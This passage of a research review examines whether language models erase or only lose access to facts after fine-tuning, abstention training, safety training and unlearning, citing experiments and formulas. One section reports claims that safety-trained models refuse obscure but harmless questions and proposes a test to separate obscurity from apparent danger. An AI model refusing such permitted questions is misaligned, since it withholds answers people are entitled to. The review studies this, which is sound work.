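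## Experiments on whether lost facts are erased or only hard to reach

A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model has lost the fact or has only stopped producing it. Using invented people makes it easier to tell, because researchers know every fact the model has learned about them. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on artificial biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, none of which could be worked out from the others. They tested each person's facts in wordings the models had not seen for that person, so the models could not pass just by repeating memorised sentences.

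When the model was then fine-tuned on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, although it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this collapse.

In models like these, attention layers assemble the person's name, feed-forward layers retrieve what is stored under it, and a later attention layer picks out the requested attribute. Disrupted attention could therefore make a stored fact unreachable without erasing it. But Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention patterns stayed very stable, and they reproduced the main results in a simple network with no attention layers. They conclude that training on new people corrupts the associations in the feed-forward layers, and they describe much of the old knowledge as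 erased.

The stable attention is some evidence against Ghosal and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning teaches a model to ignore the name. However, Ghosal and colleagues trained on questions in a new format, whereas Zucchet and colleagues used more biographies of the same kind. The evidence also doesn't establish that the facts were erased, because a change in the feed-forward layers can hide a fact without destroying it.

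### Facts that come back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tried to recover the facts after a similar collapse. They pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in 150 steps.

The researchers took copies of the model from different points in this training, retrained each one with a single pass through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining included none of the tested answers, so if those facts had been erased, the copies should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of the original training scored 96%.

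Nearly all of the 90-point drop was therefore a failure of recall. Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting* and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. Consistent with this, the first 150 training steps on the new people changed the parameters in much the same directions as the earlier question training had, as if undoing it.

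This makes flip counts harder to interpret. For example, some facts that models lost in the FactProp experiments might have come back after a refresher.

A different prompt can also bring back abilities that seem lost. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, argue that a model infers from the prompt which task to perform and that fine-tuning changes what it infers. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, cite that work and describe a stranger case, in which old facts return without a new prompt or more training on those facts.

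### How a shared shift hides facts

Palit and colleagues pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. They randomly divided the possible answers to each question between the groups, so that, for example, people in group A came from one set of towns and people in group B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's set.

Recall of group B stayed mostly intact. Recall of group A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then declined slowly. Fine-tuning included nothing about group A, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

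Palit and colleagues explain this with a simpler network that links a vector for each subject, called its key, to an answer. The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ,

where μ is the same for every fact, eᵢ belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. (In the biographies, all questions about hometowns have similar wording, which gives their keys a shared part.) The network multiplies the key by a matrix of weights to get a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length, and uses the result to score every possible answer.

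Training on a new fact changes the matrix, which also moves the hidden state of every old fact with a similar key. The fact-specific parts of two keys barely overlap, so at first the shared part dominates. The hidden state h of an old fact then moves at a rate of about

dh/dt ≈ −α · (average error gradient of the new facts).

This expression contains nothing specific to the old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction. Since the new answers all come from group B's set, the movement raises the scores of group B's towns for everyone.

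Suppose the model gives the real hometown of a person in group A a score of 5, the best wrong town in group A's set 3, and the best town in group B's set 2. If the shift adds 4 to every town in group B's set, the best of them scores 6 and becomes the model's answer. The real hometown still scores higher than every other town in group A's set, and subtracting the 4 would restore the right answer. For most of group A's facts, the simple network still ranked the right town first within group A's set, even when accuracy was at its lowest.

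Rescaling first deepens the collapse and later reverses it. Rescaling keeps the state at a fixed length, so a larger shared part shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. If the shared shift grows to three times the size of the fact-specific part, the fact-specific part falls to about 32% of its earlier strength. Early in fine-tuning, this shrinking also helps with the new facts, because the model's fact-specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned which town belongs to which new person, the shift weakens correct associations, so further training reduces the shift and the old facts become readable again.

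The slow decline has another cause. Training also moves each old hidden state slightly in its own direction, towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. These movements add up, and the rescaling doesn't undo them. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change in the transformer's scores, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained. Long training can therefore permanently damage facts while accuracy is still recovering.

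A similar pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained model, for facts that it answered correctly before fine-tuning. Recall of these facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. It never recovered when the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products. A product's type hints at its manufacturer, so presumably the shared shift kept helping the model to answer and training did not undo it. Removing the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that most of the loss was reversible, though it comes from one small model, and the two kinds of new fact also differed in other ways.

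The experiments did not compare rare facts with common ones, but given the mechanism, rarity could matter in two ways. In the hometown example, the shift had to exceed the right answer's lead of 3 to hide it. If rare facts have smaller leads, they would disappear sooner as the shift grew and return later as it shrank, even with nothing erased. Obscure answers may also be in the same position as group A's towns, because they hardly ever come up in later training.

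Post-training data may resemble the products more than the invented people. Its answers share a tone and format that stay useful throughout training, so a model might keep the shift indefinitely. This is speculation, because neither Zheng and colleagues nor Palit and colleagues tested old facts after preference training.

### Encoding and recall in released models

Calderon and colleagues measured how many facts finished models store but can't produce. They tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig. A language model with web search wrote and checked the questions, discarding facts that were easy to guess or had more than one possible answer. The researchers then checked the set by hand.

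In the test for encoding, the model receives the text that leads up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and must either continue the passage or answer a question at the end of it. It answers eight times, without reasoning first. A fact counts as encoded if most of the gradable answers are right on at least one of the two tasks.

In the recall test, the model answers four questions without seeing the passage. Two follow the order of the original text (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The model counts as recalling the fact only if most of its answers to each of the four questions are right. Calderon and colleagues run this test with and without *thinking*, in which the model writes intermediate text before its answer.

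They used page views as a popularity proxy and compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. These are the results for Google's Gemini-3-Pro, with the third row calculated from the first two and the last from the reported gains:

| | Rare facts (%) | Popular facts (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5 | 99.5 | 5.0 |
| Recalled without thinking, share of encoded facts | 63.3 | 84.6 | 21.3 |
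| Encoded and recalled without thinking, share of all facts | 59.8 | 84.2 | 24.4 |
| Recalled with thinking, share of encoded facts | 83.4 | 95.9 | 12.5 |

Very little of the 24-point gap comes from encoding. If Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the rare facts but still recalled 63.3% of the encoded ones, it would have recalled 63.0% of all rare facts instead of 59.8%. Thinking added 20.1 points to its recall of rare facts and 11.3 to its recall of popular ones.

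The encoding figures also limit how much post-training can have erased. Even if the base model had encoded every fact in the test, post-training could have erased at most 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, not counting erased facts that the finished model guessed correctly. This difference would be consistent with losing rare facts first, but the base model probably never learned some of the missing facts.

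Smaller models encoded fewer facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion, and the gap in encoding between rare and popular facts was much larger at 4 billion than in the frontier models. Most of the fine-tuning experiments used models of roughly this size, so more of their losses could be erasure than we would expect from WikiProfile.

The scoring rules make the recall gap look wider than it is. A model is counted as encoding a fact if it passes either of the two encoding tasks, but as recalling it only if it passes all four recall questions. Suppose it passes each test 80% of the time for rare facts and 95% of the time for popular ones, independently. It would then be counted as encoding 96% of rare facts and almost 100% of popular ones, but as recalling only 41% and 81%, even though all the tests were equally hard. Real results on the same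 fact are surely correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

Two other results still suggest a real distinction between facts that are encoded but not recalled and facts that are not encoded. In the models designed to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the first kind and no more than about 20% of the second. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer (74% against 82.9% for GPT-5), but not when they could choose it from a list. They seemed to have encoded the link in both directions but to have trouble producing the answer to reverse questions.

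Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons. This partly supports the claim by Badhe and colleagues that models recall rare facts only when prompts imitate the original training context. Including the surrounding passage helps, but Gemini-3-Pro recalled most of its encoded rare facts without it.

The WikiProfile results cannot show that post-training caused the recall gap, because Calderon and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions. They suggest that recall depends on the contexts in which a fact appeared during pretraining, in which case rare facts would be hard to recall even before post-training. The test also draws only on Wikipedia, so even its rare facts may be better documented than, for example, the procedural rules of a lower court.

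### Why thinking helps with simple facts

It is odd that thinking should help at all, since remembering where Oasis first played involves no chain of logic. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this with three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. They drew up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

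1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, at least one of 100 attempts will be correct 63% of the time, so this measure picks up answers that a single attempt would nearly always miss. Reasoning improved the results for all three models on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled them. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit noticeably more than simple ones.

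Part of the gain from reasoning came from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised the model's accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a set of hard factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on an easier set. Writing the sentence once helped less. Very long repetitions, beyond about 2,000 tokens on the harder set, lowered accuracy again.

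The content of the reasoning mattered more. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the gain. Recalling related facts seems to make the target easier to reach, much as the passage does in WikiProfile's encoding test. Recalling facts this way is risky for obscure subjects, because the final answer was more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts.

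### Reinforcement learning and structured knowledge

At least one kind of post-training, teaching models to reason, can make stored facts easier to reach. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues compared ordinary assistants with related reasoning models on PopQA and on classification systems such as medical codes. On PopQA, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 8 points higher than the assistant DeepSeek-V3 when prompted for a bare answer, but the two scored the same when prompted to work through related facts first. R1 probably had no more facts about these subjects than V3, but was better at searching for them without being told to.

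Most of their comparisons leave out the base model, but they tested one on multiple-choice questions about medical codes, such as 57.95, which stands for replacing a urinary catheter. These are the accuracies for versions of Qwen2.5-32B:

| Version | Bare answer (%) | With explanation (%) | Told to work through the hierarchy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Trained on another model's reasoning | 37.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
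| Assistant | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reasoning model | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

Every later version beat the base model with every prompt. Prompting alone raised the base model's score by 18 points and cut its gap with the reasoning model from 26 points to 10. Much of the gap was therefore due to difficulty reaching the knowledge or to answer format. Post-training still brought a clear net gain on lists of codes, a specialised kind of knowledge. However, the released versions went through several training stages, so the table can't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

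In a controlled experiment on Qwen3-8B by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning recovered 10.1% of the held-out facts, while supervised fine-tuning recovered only 0.96%. They then varied the procedure to find out why. Training the model once on a fixed set of its own correct answers recovered 2.4%. Repeatedly generating new answers and training on the correct ones recovered 9.6%, almost as much as full reinforcement learning. Training on newly generated answers therefore seems to matter more than penalizing wrong ones.

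Zhang and colleagues trained on rare facts and tested on held-out common ones, whose subject and answer often appear together in pretraining text, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning brings back rare knowledge. It also rewarded answers that a program could check, not answers that human raters preferred.

Training on mathematics or code doesn't automatically teach models to reason well when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The models did not produce their best reasoning for recall by default, although they needed no such instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions improved their reasoning for recall. Post-training that doesn't include recall tasks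 can therefore leave facts hard to reach.

### Evidence from inside the models

A model's internal states can contain signs of a fact that never appears in its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such signs in three assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers per question, added the correct one if it was missing, and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and estimates whether an answer is right. For each question they calculated

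K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

They compared K computed from the probe's scores with K computed from the model's output probabilities. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave BMW a probability of 76% and Volvo about 1%. The model never produced the listed answer, Volvo Buses, in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked Volvo Buses first and Volvo second.

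On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the model failed to produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts, so standard recall tests would count the fact as missing, but the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

A probe's success at recognising a right answer is weaker evidence of storage than a model's completing a passage, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it. The probe may also succeed partly by detecting which record label or manufacturer is plausible for that sort of subject. Gekhman and colleagues tested only assistants, so the knowledge could have been just as hidden in the base models.

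Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one internal state at a time with the matching state from a true statement about Paris. If a replacement shifted the model's output from "false" towards "true", they treated that position as carrying the relevant knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting maps were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

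The correlations make this match look more precise than it is. Du and colleagues set the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which makes many positions agree automatically. The maps are also averages over many statements, so they could stay the same even if the model lost individual facts.

Transplanting internal states between models is a more direct test. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to add new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues report something similar for medical codes in Qwen2.5-32B. The post-trained model's internal states stayed close to the base model's, with a slightly higher average similarity for statements of fact (0.976) than for questions (0.966). The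 researchers interpret this as evidence that post-training mainly changes how a model processes questions, but a difference of 0.01 is weak support for that conclusion.

Du and colleagues used facts that a model of this size should know well, such as which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger and what a Spanish word means in English. Their method also requires a model that can already tell the true statement from the false one. The base model is least likely to manage this for facts it barely knows, so the same comparison would be hardest to run on rare facts.

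## Safety training that withholds or removes knowledge

Developers may train a model to admit ignorance, to refuse dangerous requests, or to lose hazardous knowledge altogether, which is called unlearning. Any of these can make the model give fewer correct answers about obscure subjects, but only unlearning is intended to change what the model stores.

### Answering only above a threshold

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions about rare facts and 1,000 about popular facts, and its best answer has a 35% chance of being right on each rare question and a 90% chance on each popular one. If it always answers, it gets about 350 rare questions and 900 popular ones right. Now suppose training teaches it to answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and its confidence matches its chance of being right. It still gets about 900 popular questions right, but it gets no rare ones right because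 it no longer attempts them. On a test that marks abstentions as wrong, the model would appear to have lost every rare fact and no popular ones, although its stored knowledge has not changed. It has also stopped giving about 650 wrong answers about rare facts, which was the purpose of the training.

The loss is this extreme only because the model is equally confident about all the rare facts. If its confidence were 60% for half of them and 10% for the other half, the average would still be 35%, but the model would keep answering questions about the first half and lose only 50 of its 350 right answers. A confidence threshold withholds rare facts first only to the extent that the model is less sure of them than of common ones.

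Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes such a threshold the best strategy. The question states a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and answering a rare question at 35% confidence loses 0.30 points on average. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and even the popular questions only break even. (For t = 0.75, the paper gives the penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

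Most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give partial credit. If a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, a model should always guess. They argue that this is why models still make up answers after post-training.

This is in tension with the argument by Badhe and colleagues that RLHF teaches models to hedge on obscure questions. Which effect wins depends on the rewards. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs w and an abstention earns a, the model does best to answer when

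p > (a + w)/(1 + w).

With w = 1 and a = 0, the threshold is 0.5, and the model stops answering the rare questions in the example. If raters find "I don't know" unhelpful and lower its score to a = −0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the model answers them all. Preference training could therefore make a model answer either fewer or more questions about rare facts.

Training can also distort the confidence that the threshold relies on. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well in the base model and less well after reinforcement learning. If a model is 60% confident in answers that are right 35% of the time, it would still give those answers under a threshold of 0.5, and most of them would be wrong.

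### What facts seen once have to do with errors

Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower limit on a base model's error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Let E be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and let δ measure how far the model is from being calibrated. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

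error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. If 20% of the examples are facts seen once and δ is zero, the lower limit is about 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million, because the third term is much larger with fewer examples.

The formula uses the facts that a model has seen only once to estimate how much it has never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many things have turned up only once in a sample, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. This doesn't prove that models get wrong the facts they have seen once. A model could memorise every birthday in its training text, including those it saw once, and still make this many errors by guessing the rest.

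The result therefore provides little evidence about whether later training erases rare facts. It suggests that many of a base model's wrong answers about obscure subjects concern facts it never learned, and "I don't know" is a better answer in those cases. Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for calibrated base models, since any model can avoid them by abstaining.

The limit also depends on its assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, becomes trivial once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of statements it leaves out. Removing that dependence requires a further assumption about how probable the unseen statements are.

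### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last two rows follow from the first three:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer (%) | 52 | 1 |
| Right (%) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong (%) | 26 | 75 |
| Right, share of attempted questions (%) | 46 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, with t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |

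On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini is slightly ahead. It also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

If the two models had the same factual knowledge, 51 more abstentions per 100 questions would have removed only 2 right answers. o4-mini would then have been right on about 4% of the questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined, far below the 35% in the worked example. Abstention may therefore withhold much less knowledge in practice than the example suggests. But the models differ, and gpt-5-thinking-mini may have had more knowledge and withheld more. Both date from 2025, so the figures are also a poor guide to how often current models abstain.

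Reasoning doesn't reliably make a model decline more questions. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, and OpenAI suggests that reasoning helped them detect when they lacked the answer. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, almost never declined.

Neither comparison sorts the questions by how rare the facts are. *Head-to-Tail* does, but its chat models showed no consistent pattern.

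### Keeping silence separate from forgetting

Researchers can avoid counting unanswered questions as forgotten facts by recording each answer as right, wrong or missing, then repeating the unanswered questions with a prompt that discourages abstention. Kalai and colleagues suggest suitable wording for a confidence threshold of zero: "Make your best guess even if you are unsure."

Suppose a base model answers 1,000 questions about rare facts correctly. After safety training, it gets 600 of them right and 150 wrong, and says "I don't know" to 250. When pressed for a guess on those 250, it gets 150 right and 100 wrong. The apparent loss depends on how the researchers treat the abstentions:

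| Treatment of abstentions | Calculation | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | (150 + 250)/1,000 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 150/750 | 20% |
| Count them as still known | 150/1,000 | 15% |
| Ask again for a guess | (150 + 100)/1,000 | 25% |

Excluding abstentions can make the figure too low, as it does here, because a cautious model tends to skip questions it would have got wrong. Asking the model to guess is better, but the base model needs the same instruction, or the change of prompt could itself cause flips. Some guesses will also be right by luck, and the remaining 25% may include facts the model still encodes.

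Another check is to vary the stated threshold. If a model withholds facts only because it is cautious, it should give them correctly again as the threshold falls from 0.9 to zero. Kalai and colleagues propose comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds to test whether a model's decisions to answer match its chances of being right.

### Refusing harmless questions

In a refusal, unlike an abstention, the model treats the request as dangerous rather than difficult. Badhe and colleagues claim that models also refuse obscure but harmless questions on safety grounds, but they give no refusal rates to support this. The claim is plausible because safety data may contain few harmless examples from specialist fields such as toxicology, so a model might learn to associate the vocabulary of those fields with danger.

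Lambert and colleagues' experiment with Tülu 3 is some evidence against the idea that safety training generally makes rare knowledge less accessible. The safety examples barely changed the model's accuracy on PopQA, so they can't have made it refuse many obscure questions it could otherwise answer. But PopQA covers topics like who directed a film, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to a question about an obscure poison.

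Safety training may even have less effect in languages with little text online. Badhe and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues, who found that models were more likely to produce unsafe content in such languages and followed instructions less well. This finding concerns harmful requests, so a model could still refuse too many harmless ones, but it makes it hard to claim that safety training affects everything rare most strongly.

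Tests of refusal also need to separate obscurity from apparent danger. A model that refuses to name the bacterium that causes melioidosis, a little-known tropical disease, may do so because the question is about dangerous bacteria. A fair test would also ask what causes plague, and add a famous and an obscure question from a harmless field such as painting. If obscurity causes refusals, the model should refuse the obscure question more often in both fields. If it refuses both bacteria questions equally often and answers both painting questions, obscurity is not the cause.

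### Are rare facts easier to remove?

In unlearning, the developer chooses a set of facts to remove and usually a second set to protect. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and adjusts the parameters to make the right answers less likely. Gradient difference does the same while also training on the protected facts. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) resembles DPO without a preferred answer, and minimises

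(2/β) · log(1 + (P/P₀)^β),

where P is the current probability of the answer to be removed and P₀ is its probability before unlearning. With β = 1, the downward push on the answer's log probability is proportional to 2r/(1 + r), where r = P/P₀. It starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before. Gradient ascent has no such brake, which helps to explain why it so often wrecks a model.

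Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, directly tested whether the frequency of facts in training data affects unlearning. They trained small GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies, showing one sixth of the biographies ten times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the models answered new questions about both groups of people with similar accuracy, around 80%. The researchers then used questions and answers to make the models unlearn facts such as people's employers.

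In the smallest model, gradient ascent pushed accuracy on those questions below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers asked the model to complete a biography from its opening, it did about 20 percentage points better for the frequent people. The model had therefore kept more about them, even though its accuracy on questions was similar for both groups. The larger models retained more of the biographies even as they stopped answering the questions.

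By contrast, after the model was trained to say "I don't know", it could still complete the biographies at least 98% of the time, whether it had seen them often or seldom. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a model can stop answering without losing the facts it has stored. However, the training used one fixed reply, which Krishnan and colleagues think the model simply memorised, and a developer's safety data would be more varied.

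Krishnan and colleagues repeated the unlearning tests on an SFT version of OLMo 7B, using real questions about capitals, authors and other topics. They counted how often each fact's subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the pretraining text. The typical fact in the frequent group appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical fact in the rare group. When unlearning did similar damage to the model's other abilities, its score fell further on the rare facts. Even when the model stopped answering questions about the frequent facts, its score on true-or-false versions of them stayed at 99% or above.

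This is fairly strong evidence that rare facts are easier to remove, because it uses real pretraining counts and an experiment that controlled exposure. Frequency is not the only influence, though. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that the order of earlier training affected how deeply Llama 3.2 3B forgot. For four of six training orders, only the targeted text became less likely. For the other two, so did the related text used to test for deeper forgetting.

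### When fine-tuning comes first

Fine-tuning a model on the facts before removing them can reverse the order in which rare and popular facts are lost. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DUET from 28,600 Wikidata facts that Llama 3.1 8B could already answer, at least approximately. They measured popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia have articles on the subject and the answer. For the main tests, they removed the least or most popular 5% of facts about cities, either from the released base model or from a copy they had first fine-tuned on all the facts. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the output's wording matches the expected answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

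| Model and facts removed | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, rare | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Base model, popular | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned model, rare | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned model, popular | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

In the base model, scores on the rare facts fell as expected, but scores on the popular ones rose. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning acted as extra training on familiar material. It might also have made the model's answers shorter or tidier, which can raise ROUGE-L without any change in knowledge.

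In the fine-tuned model, all three methods lowered scores more for popular facts than for rare ones. This seems to conflict with the paper's summary, which says popular facts are substantially harder to erase. The figures come from one topic and one learning rate, and the paper reports that results changed sharply with the learning rate.

In *The Silence of the Facts*, a student workshop paper, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with UNLamb, a benchmark of 11,600 PopQA questions. They first fine-tuned Llama models on all the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model originally scored 0.05 on the least popular 15% of questions and 0.54 on the most popular 15%. After fine-tuning, it scored at least 0.97 on both, so it had learned most of the rare facts during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

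The researchers then removed either the least popular or the most popular 10% of facts. "Other facts" are the 80% in between. The RMU method pushes the model's internal states for the targeted facts towards a random direction.

| Method | Rare facts, when targeted | Other facts, after removing rare ones | Popular facts, when targeted | Other facts, after removing popular ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
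| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Popular facts fell further under gradient ascent and NPO, and rare ones fell further under the other two methods, so it is hard to conclude from this table that popular facts resist removal. In Gemma 7B, however, gradient ascent cut the score for rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25 but only from 0.91 to 0.85 for popular ones. Gemma had learned the rare facts much less thoroughly during fine-tuning.

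These results could be consistent if unlearning depends on how strongly the model has learned a fact beforehand. Rare facts were easier to remove than common ones in Gemma and in the DUET base model, where they started out weaker. They were no easier to remove, or were even harder, once fine-tuning had brought both groups close to a perfect score. Krishnan and colleagues' biographies complicate this explanation because both groups started with similar accuracy on questions, but the tenfold difference in exposure may have left a difference in strength that the questions didn't detect.

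### Damage to neighbouring facts

Removing popular facts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did more damage to its knowledge of other facts than removing rare ones, partly because it removed more of the targeted knowledge. With NPO, scores on other facts fell about 0.27 points for every point lost on the targeted popular facts, and 0.26 for every point lost on the targeted rare facts. With gradient ascent and RMU, this ratio was roughly twice as high for popular facts as for rare ones. The comparison is rough because damage may not grow in proportion to forgetting.

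Removing rare facts also damaged other knowledge. After gradient ascent, the score for facts that shared an answer with the removed rare ones fell from 0.99 to 0.77, while the score for other facts in general fell only to 0.87. But many of the facts that shared an answer could be about well-known subjects, since an obscure person's birthplace may be a famous city, and Borisiuk and colleagues don't report the rare ones separately.

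Their test of facts that share a subject is harder to interpret. UNLamb measures a fact's popularity by its subject's page views, so facts about the same subject should nearly always be in the same group, leaving few neighbours to test. Some of the 195 neighbours of rare facts may be about different things with the same name. It is therefore still unclear whether removing one rare fact damages what a model knows about related obscure subjects.

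The worst damage barely showed on standard benchmarks, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed it. After gradient ascent on the popular facts, the score for the other facts fell from 0.99 to 0.41, but accuracy on MMLU fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%. The model had learned many of the other facts during recent fine-tuning, so they may have been easier to lose than knowledge from pretraining.

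### From deliberate removal to accidental loss

Unlearning applies pressure directly to the chosen facts, while ordinary post-training rarely mentions obscure facts. In the margin model, a fact flips when the disturbance exceeds its margin. Krishnan and colleagues' results suggest that rare facts have smaller margins, or something like them, which supports half of the argument that models lose rare facts first. The results can't show whether RLHF or SFT on unrelated material disturbs rare facts as much as popular ones. If that training disturbs rare facts much less, they could be easy to remove deliberately and still survive post-training better than popular ones. The accidental flips in the FactProp experiments would be compatible with that.

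The loss of facts that nobody targeted for removal more closely resembles accidental loss. Researchers could sort these facts by popularity and count how many the model loses at each level. UNLamb's protected set is poorly suited to this because it leaves out the least and most popular facts, which matter most for the comparison.

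## What measures against forgetting show about its cause

The methods that limit forgetting give some clues about its cause. If rehearsing old text prevents a loss, for example, the lack of rehearsal was probably part of the cause. But preventing a loss doesn't show whether training would have erased the knowledge or only made it harder to retrieve.

### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

An early example comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained GPT-3 with RLHF to produce OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and scores fell on several standard tests. To limit this, they added a third term to the quantity that training maximises:

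average reward − β · KL(new model, starting model) + γ · average log probability of pretraining text.

For every response the model wrote during RLHF, it also trained on eight random examples from GPT-3's pretraining data. These are the scores for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt (each test has its own scale, out of 100):

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
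|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

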